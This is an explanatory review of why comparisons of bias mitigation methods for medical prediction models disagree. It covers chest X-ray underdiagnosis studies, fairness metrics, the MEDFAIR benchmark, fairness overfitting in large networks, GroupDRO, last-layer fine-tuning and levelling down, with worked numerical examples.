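# Benchmarking Fairness Methods on Medical Data: Why Comparisons of Bias Mitigation Disagree

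## What a fairness benchmark compares

Medical prediction models use an image or a health record to estimate whether a patient has a disease or will develop one. Many work less well for some groups of patients than for others. A bias mitigation method is a change to the data, the training or the decision rule that is meant to reduce these differences. A fairness benchmark runs several of these methods on the same data, under the same rules, and compares them with ordinary training.

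The best-known case involves chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three large public collections of American chest X-rays and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. The networks could label an image "no finding", meaning that it showed none of the listed diseases. The study measured how often patients who did have a disease received this label, an error it calls underdiagnosis. In MIMIC-CXR, the collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The opposite error, flagging a healthy patient as ill, was less common in the under-served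 groups, so the networks leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply making more errors of both kinds. By contrast, in the collection from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital that selects its patients, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though the figure for the over-80s is based on very few test images.

Newer models show gaps of the same kind. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports rather than from disease labels. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On a Spanish collection, the rates for men and women differed by 24.1 points for one finding, multiple nodules. Three radiologists who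 read 666 test images had smaller gaps between groups than the model did on the same images.

The cause of such gaps is disputed. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that disease is not equally common in the groups the 2021 study compared. In Stanford's CheXpert collection, "no finding" applies to 7 to 9% of women over 40 and to 14 to 21% of women under 40, depending on race. A single cut-off for all groups would then give unequal error rates even if the link between image and disease were the same in each. They conclude that the experiment cannot distinguish a biased model from biased data, which leaves open whether the models are fair.

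Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to reduce bias, and they report that nearly all of them work. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 and found that 86% reported success. These studies cannot be compared directly because they share no definition of success and no threshold for it, and the reviewers suspect that failures go unpublished. The studies also rarely test methods on the same tasks and data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, catalogued 63 imaging studies. Among those that use adversarial training, one outlines the heart on MRI scans and compares how well the outlines match, another classifies skin lesions, and a third uses X-rays and mammograms that outsiders cannot obtain. Researchers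 have not agreed on how to measure fairness either. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers, of which only 19 were intended for health care.

Using the same data would not be enough to fix this. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out that papers also train and tune their models differently, and that some compare a new method with an undertrained baseline. A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, covers faces and everyday photographs as well as skin images.

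### The task and its measures

For each patient, a dataset holds an input *x* (an image or a record), a label *y* (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) and a sensitive attribute *s*, such as age, sex, race or skin type. Patients with the same value of *s* form a subgroup, and benchmarks compare performance across subgroups. For example, *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an intensive-care alarm that predicts sepsis from the health record and may behave differently for Black and white patients. The model *h* turns the input into a risk score between 0 and 1, and a decision threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

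Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the model with the smallest average error over all *n* training patients:

h(ERM) = the h that minimises (1/n) · Σ error(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The attribute *s* does not appear in the formula. A subgroup with 5% of the patients contributes 5% of the terms, so a model can do badly on it with little effect on the total. ERM is the baseline in every comparison.

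An invented example shows what the common measures pick up. One model, with one threshold, serves two subgroups of a thousand patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 |
| Sick and flagged | 170 | 70 |
| Sick and missed | 30 | 30 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 92.5% |
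| AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 7% |

The true positive rate is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. The model misses 30 sick people in each group, but group B has half as many sick people, so its miss rate is 30%, compared with 15% in group A. Accuracy is still higher in group B because that group has more healthy patients and the model classifies most of them correctly. In the chest X-ray studies, the positive label is "no finding", so the false positive rate for that label is the miss rate described here.

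Unlike these rates, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model can rank patients well and still get their level of risk wrong. Calibration measures how closely predicted risk matches the observed share of sick patients. In group A, the model predicts an average risk of 20% and 20% are sick. In group B, it predicts 7% and 10% are sick, so a doctor who relied on the scores would underestimate the risk for group B.

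Group fairness requires equal performance, or equal error rates, across subgroups. In the example, the AUC gap is 0.04. Equalised odds is a stricter form that requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates; here the gaps are 15 and 5 points. Some benchmarks combine the two into one score, 1 minus the average gap, which is 0.90 here. A model with a 5-point true positive gap and a 15-point false positive gap would also score 0.90, although its subgroups would differ more in false alarms than in missed cases. Matos and colleagues advise against the combined metric because it doesn't distinguish between these errors.

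When disease is more common in one group, equal error rates also make a positive result less reliable in the other. Suppose the model flagged 85% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in group B, as it does in group A. It would then flag 85 sick and 90 healthy people in group B, and a flagged patient there would be sick 49% of the time, against 68% in group A. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a general result that, when disease rates differ, only a perfect classifier can equalise the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the chance that a flagged patient is sick.

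Max-min fairness measures a model by its performance in the subgroup it serves worst, regardless of the gap between subgroups. If U(h, s) is the performance of model *h* in subgroup *s*, the fairest model maximises the minimum of U(h, s) over all subgroups. A rival model with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would win by this standard, because its lower AUC is above the first model's 0.88, but lose by group fairness, because its gap of 0.05 is larger. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) suggest in *MEDFAIR* that the choice of criterion should depend on how the model is used. They would prioritise a small gap where patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds. For diagnosis they prefer max-min fairness, because it gives no reason to make any group's results worse.

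### How the methods work

Rebalancing methods resample or reweight the training data. Resampling draws patients from small subgroups more often, so that every subgroup is equally likely to be drawn. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies each patient's error by a weight. The weights can be set for each combination of subgroup and diagnosis so that subgroup no longer predicts diagnosis in the weighted data.

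GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a worst-group training method, computes the error for each subgroup and minimises the largest one instead of the average. The original version combined this with strong regularisation, which constrains the network's weights to make memorising the training patients harder.

A fairness penalty adds a second term to the average error, so that training minimises error + λ · gap. The developer sets λ, and a larger λ allows more error in return for a smaller gap. GapReg and MCDP, both in NH-Fair, use such a penalty.

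Adversarial methods alter a neural network's representation of an image, the list of numbers that the network computes from the image and then uses to make the diagnosis. They train a second network to predict the patient's sex or age from the representation, while training the first network to make that prediction fail. The aim is to remove the attribute from the representation so that the diagnosis cannot depend on it.

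Disentanglement has the same goal, but it splits the representation into a part for the disease and a part for the attribute instead of erasing the attribute. It pushes the two parts to be independent and computes the diagnosis from the disease part alone.

Separate classifiers instead use the attribute. All subgroups share one representation, but each has its own final layer, so the rule linking image features to diagnosis can differ between, say, younger and older patients. Each final layer is trained on data from fewer patients than a single shared layer would be.

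Weight averaging uses no information about subgroups. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) averages the weights from every step within a window, which it sets using the error on validation data from patients held back from training. The averaged weights tend to lie in a flat region, where small changes to them hardly raise the error, and such models often perform better on unfamiliar data. SWAD comes from research on keeping models accurate in new settings, not from fairness research.

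Threshold adjustment gives each subgroup its own cut-off without changing the trained model. In the example, a lower cut-off for group B would catch some of the 30 missed patients but cause more false alarms. The method takes little computation, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that cut-offs are unreliable for small subgroups and that the number of cut-offs grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Equalising both error rates is harder. As the cut-off moves, each subgroup's true positive rate plotted against its false positive rate forms a curve. Where the curves do not cross, equal rates require random decisions that deliberately make the model worse for one group. The clinic must also know each patient's subgroup when it uses the model.

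### MEDFAIR as a model of a benchmark

MEDFAIR, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, claims to be the first comprehensive fairness benchmark for medical imaging. It has ten public datasets, each with a yes-or-no diagnosis.

| Dataset | Images | Diagnosis | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | No finding | 370,955 | Age, sex, race |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | No finding | 222,793 | Age, sex, race |
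| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin photographs | Malignant lesion | 16,012 | Skin type |
| HAM10000 | Skin, magnified | Malignant lesion | 9,948 | Age, sex |
| OL3I | CT slices | Heart disease a year later | 8,139 | Age, sex |
| ADNI 1.5T | Brain MRI | Alzheimer's disease | 550 | Age, sex |
| PAPILA | Retina photographs | Glaucoma | 420 | Age, sex |
| OCT | Retina scans | Macular degeneration | 384 | Age |
| COVID-CT-MD | Lung CT | COVID-19 | 308 | Age, sex |
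| ADNI 3T | Brain MRI | Alzheimer's disease | 110 | Age, sex |

The dataset sizes span more than three orders of magnitude, though the smallest is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 182 scans for ADNI 3T. The spread is deliberate, since hospitals often have only a few hundred scans of a given kind and can't use a method that needs 200,000. The datasets also differ in their possible causes of bias, such as unreliable labels or disease rates that vary with age.

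Zong and colleagues compare ERM with ten mitigation methods on these data: resampling, separate classifiers, three adversarial methods (LAFTR, CFair and LNL), two disentanglement methods (EnD and ODR), GroupDRO, SWAD, and SAM, which searches directly for the flat regions that SWAD reaches by averaging. All ten act during training. MEDFAIR does not include threshold adjustment, the remedy that takes the least effort, so it cannot show whether that would have done as well.

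Zong and colleagues kept everything else as constant as they could. They trained the same network, ResNet-18, with every method, in a two-dimensional or three-dimensional version. They chose this network, which is small by current standards, because a larger one would overfit the small datasets and because the original papers on several of the methods had used it. For each method and each pairing of dataset and attribute, an automatic search used 20 runs to tune the learning rate and the method's own settings. They then repeated each experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and reported the mean and the spread. They also applied three different rules for choosing which trained model to keep. The study required more than 7,000 trained models and 6,800 hours of computing on graphics processors.

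For each model, MEDFAIR reports the AUC over all patients to measure overall performance, the AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups to measure group fairness, and the AUC of the worst-served subgroup to measure max-min fairness. It also reports calibration error, error rates and equalised odds as supplementary measures. It then applies a significance test to the methods' ranks across datasets to check whether any method is reliably better than the others. Most tests are in-distribution, on patients from the same source as the training data. Two pairs of datasets, the chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford and the brain scans from weaker and stronger MRI magnets, also allow out-of-distribution tests, in which a model trained on one dataset is tested on the other. MEDFAIR considers one attribute at a time, so it has no measure for groups defined by more than one, such as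 the Hispanic women in the X-ray study.

Anyone who builds a benchmark of this kind has to settle the same matters, whether or not the paper mentions them:

1. whether to judge a method by the fairness it reaches on its training patients or on new ones;
2. whether a smaller gap counts as success when some patients end up with worse predictions;
3. how much tuning each method gets, ERM included, and which rule selects the model to keep;
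4. which methods, diseases and kinds of data to include;
5. how many datasets and repeated runs to use, and what statistical test a method has to pass before it counts as better;
6. which metric ranks the methods, and how far to trust the labels in the test data;
7. which attributes and cut-points define the subgroups, and what caused the bias in each dataset;
8. whether to test at the hospital that supplied the training data or at another one.

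## Why fairness learned in training can fail on new patients

A bias mitigation method that acts during training can only equalise results among the training patients, but a benchmark measures fairness on other patients. A small model, such as a logistic regression with a few dozen weights, is often about equally fair on both sets of patients. A large neural network can treat subgroups equally in the training data but fail to do so on new patients, which researchers call fairness overfitting.

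### How a penalty loses its force

Fairness penalties, which add λ · gap to the average training error, differ in how they measure the gap. The equal-loss penalty uses the difference between two subgroups' average errors:

minimise L + λ · |L(A) − L(B)|

Here L is the average error over all training patients, and L(A) and L(B) are the averages within subgroups A and B. The equalised-odds penalty compares false alarms and missed cases instead:

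minimise L + λ · (false alarm gap + missed case gap)

false alarm gap = |(1/n(A)) · Σ over A of p(1 − y) − (1/n(B)) · Σ over B of p(1 − y)|

missed case gap = |(1/n(A)) · Σ over A of (1 − p)y − (1/n(B)) · Σ over B of (1 − p)y|

In these formulas, *p* is the predicted risk, *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of patients. A healthy patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the false alarm sum, and a sick patient with the same predicted risk adds 0.7 to the missed case sum. The penalty uses risks rather than yes-or-no decisions because training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a small step changes a risk slightly but usually doesn't change any decision.

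Suppose that early in training the average error is 0.60 in group A and 0.70 in group B. With λ set to 1, the penalty adds 0.10 to the total, and training can lower the total by favouring group B. But a large network has enough weights to memorise individual patients, so as training continues the errors might fall to 0.010 and 0.012. The gap is then 0.002, and the penalty adds almost nothing. A larger λ helps little, since a network that fits every patient perfectly has a gap of zero whatever λ is. The equalised-odds penalty shrinks too, because once *p* is near 0 for every healthy patient and near 1 for every sick one, all the terms in its sums are near zero.

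The network has no memorised answers for new patients, so its predictions depend on the features it learned. These features may work less well for group B, for instance because fewer of the training patients came from that group. The penalty never measured that difference. A small model, by contrast, cannot memorise its data, so it always makes some errors in training, and a penalty changes how those errors are distributed between the subgroups.

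In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) show the effect on PAPILA, MEDFAIR's small collection of retina photographs. They adapted a large pretrained image network to detect glaucoma. It classified the training photographs perfectly, so its AUC was the same in both subgroups. On validation photographs, it performed worse for one subgroup than for the other.

Some researchers replace the penalty with a constraint, a fixed limit that the gap may not exceed. A network that fits all its training patients satisfies this limit automatically, so the same problem arises. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared three algorithms on US census data and also found that the field still has no standard way to train deep networks under constraints.

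### The evidence from chest X-rays

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They split 223,413 images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection, into a training set (80%) and a validation set (20%). They trained a DenseNet-121 network to recognise five findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They then tested it on CheXpert's own test set of 234 images labelled by radiologists.

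They tried the two penalties above and a disparate-impact penalty, which pushes the model to give men and women positive predictions at the same rate. They also tried max-min training, which at each step reduces the error for whichever sex has the larger error. The table gives the AUC gap between men and women, averaged over the five findings.

| Training method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
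| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate-impact penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Max-min training | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The training gap was 0.002 with or without the equalised-odds penalty, but on the test set the penalty nearly doubled the gap, from 0.047 to 0.087. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a large network less fair than ordinary training does.

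The validation results do not support such a strong conclusion. The penalties made very little difference on the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, compared with 234 in the test set. The validation gap was between 0.005 and 0.011 for all three penalties and 0.007 for ordinary training. The test gaps are also unstable, as expected with so few images. With the disparate-impact penalty, the test gap for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) was 0.007 at one setting of λ and 0.106 at another, while the validation gap was 0.011 at both.

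CheXpert was also a weak test of the penalties, because ordinary training left hardly any gap between the sexes to remove. Men and women both had an average validation AUC of 0.753. The penalties had not quite vanished, because the network did not fit its training data perfectly. Its average training AUC was about 0.95, and for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) it was 0.88. The equal-loss penalty, which had the smallest test gap, lowered the average training AUC to 0.907 and raised the validation AUC to about 0.77, so it may have helped mainly by making the network memorise less.

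The same paper has clearer evidence from face recognition, where the test set holds 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who are not in the training data. An ordinary network was 3.0 percentage points more accurate for men than for women in training and 4.6 points more accurate for men on the test set. With a moderate equal-loss penalty, the network was 0.5 points more accurate for women in training but still 4.3 points more accurate for men on the test set.

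Another method in that paper forces the network to separate women's faces more widely from one another. It cut a larger network's accuracy gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set, but raised the gap from 4.2 points to 8.1 on people outside it. A medical model could similarly be fair on follow-up scans of its training patients but unfair on new patients.

### Why GroupDRO needs regularisation

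GroupDRO, which minimises the largest subgroup error, has the same weakness as the penalties. If a network brings every patient's training error close to zero, the average error, which ERM minimises, and the largest subgroup error are both close to zero. The training data then give no reason to prefer a different model under GroupDRO than under ERM.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three non-medical tasks, each with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, the network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network recognises blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether two sentences contradict each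 other, and words such as "never" are more common in pairs that do. The subgroups are combinations of label and clue, such as blond men. The table gives test accuracy in the worst subgroup.

| Training | Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
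| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Stopped early | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Stopped early | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on the training examples of every subgroup. GroupDRO then had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it led by 17 points despite a perfect fit. The argument from zero error therefore explains why GroupDRO can lose its advantage, but the loss is not inevitable.

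Regularisation restores GroupDRO's advantage over ERM because it prevents a perfect fit to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the usual penalty on large weights a thousandfold for CelebA and ten thousandfold for Waterbirds. The networks could no longer get every training example right, so the training objective affected which ones they got wrong. On CelebA, training accuracy in the worst subgroup was 40% with ERM and 93% with GroupDRO. Stopping training early had the same effect, and GroupDRO's average test accuracy was then at most three points lower than ERM's. Regularisation alone is not enough, because it left ERM's worst subgroup on both datasets further behind than before.

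In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether GroupDRO outperforms subsampling, a simpler method that discards examples at random until every subgroup is as small as the smallest, then trains as usual. They used the same three datasets plus a fourth dataset of online comments, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. Accuracy in the worst subgroup averaged 80.5% for GroupDRO, 78.8% for subsampling and 73.5% for ERM. Most of GroupDRO's lead over subsampling came from MultiNLI.

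They then chose only among models trained with a weak weight penalty and without early stopping. GroupDRO lost 10.3 points and ERM lost 9.4, but subsampling lost only 1.5. Subsampling was then about seven points ahead of GroupDRO, which was still about six points ahead of ERM.

GroupDRO and reweighting keep every example and change only how much each one's error counts, which matters little once the error is almost zero. Subsampling removes examples, so the network fits a different dataset. Idrissi and colleagues explain this with logistic regression. When a line can separate two classes perfectly, long training without regularisation leads to the line with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the nearest examples. Reweighting keeps those examples, so the line stays where it is, but subsampling may remove some of them and move it.

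However, subsampling discards a lot of data. For CelebA, it keeps 5,548 of the 162,770 training images. A hospital with a few hundred scans could rarely spare such a large share, even though networks memorise small datasets most easily.

### Penalties that equalise the wrong thing

Even a penalty that carries over to new patients may not close the gap that a benchmark measures. Medical benchmarks often compare AUCs, which are hard to adjust directly during training. Penalties therefore use a substitute such as average error, but groups with equal average error can still have different AUCs.

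An invented example with four patients in each group shows why. The error here is cross-entropy, the usual training error for a classifier. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, two sick patients | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| Predicted risk, two healthy patients | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
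| Average error | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The equal-loss penalty is zero, but the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one in group A and gets one of the four sick-healthy pairs wrong in group B. The losses are equal because the model's confident correct predictions in group B offset its mistakes there.

The equalised-odds penalty has a similar weakness, because it divides by all the patients in a subgroup, while the true miss rate divides by the sick patients only. In the two-group example of the previous section, the model missed 30 sick patients in each group of 1,000, and the real miss rates were 15% and 30%. If the model's decisions are treated as risks of 0 and 1, the formula gives a missed-case gap of zero. When disease is more common in one group, as it often is in medical data, this penalty can push the model towards unequal miss rates.

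Cherepanova and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch. They applied the penalties to the validation set instead of the training set, because the network had not already fitted the validation patients. The AUC gap on that set rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. They suggest that the network overfitted the penalty and that the penalties are poor substitutes for the AUC gap. The second explanation seems more likely, because overfitting a good substitute would have reduced the AUC gap on those patients.

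A penalty may also close the gap it targets and open another, an effect known as fairness gerrymandering. Suppose that four groups of equal size begin with these accuracies, and that a penalty then equalises accuracy by sex:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80% | 90% |
| Older women | 80% | 80% |
| Younger men | 90% | 90% |
| Older men | 90% | 80% |

The gap between men and women falls from 10 points to zero, while the gap between younger and older patients rises from zero to 10. This can happen in a large network because images that share a feature, such as signs of age, tend to lie close together in its representation, so a shift in the decision boundary can change the diagnosis for a whole cluster of similar patients.

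Cherepanova and colleagues found that on CheXpert, the equal-loss penalty reduced the test gap between the sexes for consolidation from 0.088 to 0.016, while differences between age groups grew. This evidence is weak because the test set has only 234 images, which leaves very few in each age group. Their results on faces are stronger evidence. With the method that separates women's faces more widely, dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the images that the network newly got wrong and 3.8% of those that it newly got right. On a second dataset, with race labels, the same model's accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces.

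Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute from the representation, but this can widen the accuracy gap. Cherepanova and colleagues used it on a face recognition network until a second network could no longer distinguish men from women. When the method altered the women's images, the accuracy gap grew from 4.6 to 8.4 points. When it altered the men's, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell for both sexes (levelling down).

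### A bound on fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, asked how far fairness on new data can fall short of fairness in training. They define fairness overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. Their main case is demographic parity, which requires the same average prediction in both groups. With fixed group sizes n₀ and n₁ and *n* training examples in total, the simplest form of their bound is:

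fairness overfitting ≤ √[ (n/2) · (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² · I ]

The term *I* is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training examples. It measures how much the weights reveal about the people in the training data, and it is large when the network has memorised those people's data. In words, a model's fairness carries over to new people if the model retains little about the people it trained on and neither group is small.

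The bound is higher when the same number of people is split unevenly between the groups. With 500 people in each group, the two fractions add up to 0.0040. With 900 in one group and 100 in the other, they add up to 0.0109, so the bound is 2.7 times as high for the same amount of memorisation. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label. In medical data, this is usually the sick patients in the smaller subgroup, who may number only a few dozen.

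Sagawa and colleagues had seen this pattern on Waterbirds. Even with a strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest subgroup, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. They added a term to GroupDRO that grows as a subgroup gets smaller, so that training puts more emphasis on small subgroups. Accuracy in the worst subgroup rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The formula gives an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that a model will be unfair. The limit is also hard to compute for a network with millions of weights. Laakom and colleagues therefore derived tighter limits that use the model's predictions or errors, and tested them on criminal records and census data. These limits rose and fell with the observed overfitting. All the methods overfitted, most of all with few training examples, and some fairness penalties led to twice as much overfitting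 as ERM.

The bound suggests a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 criminal records and sex as the attribute, this cut the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. For the second penalty, balanced batches may have helped partly by making the penalty work better during training, as well as by reducing overfitting. Without them, its gap was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 records, whereas overfitting should shrink as the data grow.

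### Training fewer weights

If a network fails because it can memorise its training patients, one answer is to let the fairness method change only a few of its weights. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) first train the whole network with ERM. They then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with a fairness penalty, using data with equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and label.

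This can work only if ordinary training has already produced useful features for every subgroup. Mao and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where their ERM network classified hair colour with 94.6% accuracy on average but only 26.8% in the worst subgroup. They made images showing only the hair from the photographs and retrained the last layer on 428 of them. On the remaining hair-only images, accuracy in the worst subgroup was 86.3%. The network had therefore already learned useful features for blond hair, but its original last layer used them poorly.

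They then compared versions of the method on CelebA and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the network predicts whether someone is over 35. The table shows the equalised-odds gap between men and women, defined here as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Method | CelebA, training | CelebA, test | UTKFace, training | UTKFace, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
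| Whole network with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| Last layer only | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.069 | 0.104 |
| Last layer, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.026 |

The first row shows fairness overfitting most clearly. On CelebA, the gap was zero in training and 50 points on the test set. The full method reduced the test gap to 11 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. On UTKFace, retraining the last layer did not help by itself. Retraining it on balanced data lowered the test gap from 14 points to 10, and adding the penalty lowered it to 3.

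The last layer may not be the best one to retrain. Mao and colleagues also retrained other parts of the network on balanced data with the penalty. Every part except the input layer worked, and an early block usually worked best. They did not retrain the whole network on balanced data, so their comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from training fewer weights and how much from balancing.

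Dutt and colleagues' method, FairTune, uses a search to choose which parts of a network to train. Their network has 12 layers with three components each, and the search decides whether to train or freeze each of the 36 components. It trains the network with one combination after another and keeps the one that performs best on the worst-served subgroup of the validation set. They report that FairTune was fairer than ordinary training on a range of medical imaging datasets. Because the search measures fairness on patients outside the training set, a network can't score well just by fitting the training data perfectly, though a long search could still overfit a small validation set.

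For chest X-rays, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that replacing a network's last layer with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made performance more equal by sex, age and race without lowering overall performance. But a frozen network with a small trainable part is not fair by default. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), Gupta, Stanley and colleagues added three kinds of small classifier to Rad-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray network that they kept frozen. The classifier with the best overall performance did not consistently have smaller gaps between subgroups. The network's early layers held the least information about race but produced the largest gaps, which is another reason to doubt that removing an attribute from the representation makes a model fair.

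In *Looking Beyond What You See*, Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2023) applied a method similar to Mao and colleagues' to MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. They defined eight subgroups by race, income and health insurance, and trained a network with ERM to recognise 14 labels. They then retrained its last layer on 2,500 X-rays from each subgroup, with an equalised-odds penalty and extra weight for rare findings.

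| Method | Equalised-odds gap | Weighted accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.424 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 0.381 | 0.629 | 0.780 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.368 | 0.653 | 0.781 |
| Last layer, balanced data, penalty and extra weight | 0.322 | 0.605 | 0.776 |

The full method reduced the gap by about a quarter, far less than on the face datasets. The best-served and worst-served of the eight subgroups still differed by 32 points on average. Weighted accuracy, which corrects for rare findings, fell by four points, while the AUC fell by only one. This suggests that the method mostly changed which patients scored above a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and had little effect on the ranking of sick and healthy patients. Using balanced data without the penalty reduced the gap less but slightly raised weighted accuracy. Moukheiber and colleagues report only averages across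 subgroups, so the smaller gap could come from better predictions for the worst-served patients or worse ones for everyone else.

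## How equal performance can mean worse performance for every group

The performance gap between two subgroups shrinks if the worse-served group improves, if the better-served group gets worse, or if both get worse and the better-served group declines more. Closing a gap by making performance worse is called levelling down. A gap measure gives the same fairness score whether both subgroups have an AUC of 0.90, 0.60 or 0.50, which is no better than chance.

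A method that levels down has often solved its optimization problem correctly. That problem is usually to minimize errors while keeping the gap between groups at zero, and the solution with the fewest errors may misdiagnose patients in the better-served group who would have been diagnosed correctly without the constraint.

### Why lowering the better-served group is cheap

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick patients, and a well-calibrated model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. It finds 80 of the sick patients in group A and 60 in group B. A fairness method can move each group's cut-off, which first changes the decisions for patients whose predicted risk is closest to it.

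| Patients near the cut-off | Sick | Healthy | Change | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, risk 56% | 10 | 8 | Stop flagging | 2 |
| Group A, risk 71% | 10 | 4 | Stop flagging | 6 |
| Group B, risk 45% | 10 | 12 | Start flagging | 2 |
| Group B, risk 25% | 10 | 30 | Start flagging | 20 |

In the first row, the model misses 10 more sick patients but raises 8 fewer false alarms, so it makes 2 more errors in total. The method can combine these changes in several ways:

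| Option | Found in A | Found in B | Sick patients missed | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Raise B to A's level | 80 | 80 | 40 | 22 |
| Lower A to B's level | 60 | 60 | 80 | 8 |
| Meet in the middle | 70 | 70 | 60 | 4 |
| Raise B halfway | 80 | 70 | 50 | 2 |

If the method must equalise the true positive rates with as few errors as possible, it will raise group B's rate and lower group A's until they match. Ten more sick patients in group B get a correct diagnosis, and ten in group A lose theirs. The losses in group A close the rest of the gap but don't help group B, which gains just as much in the last row.

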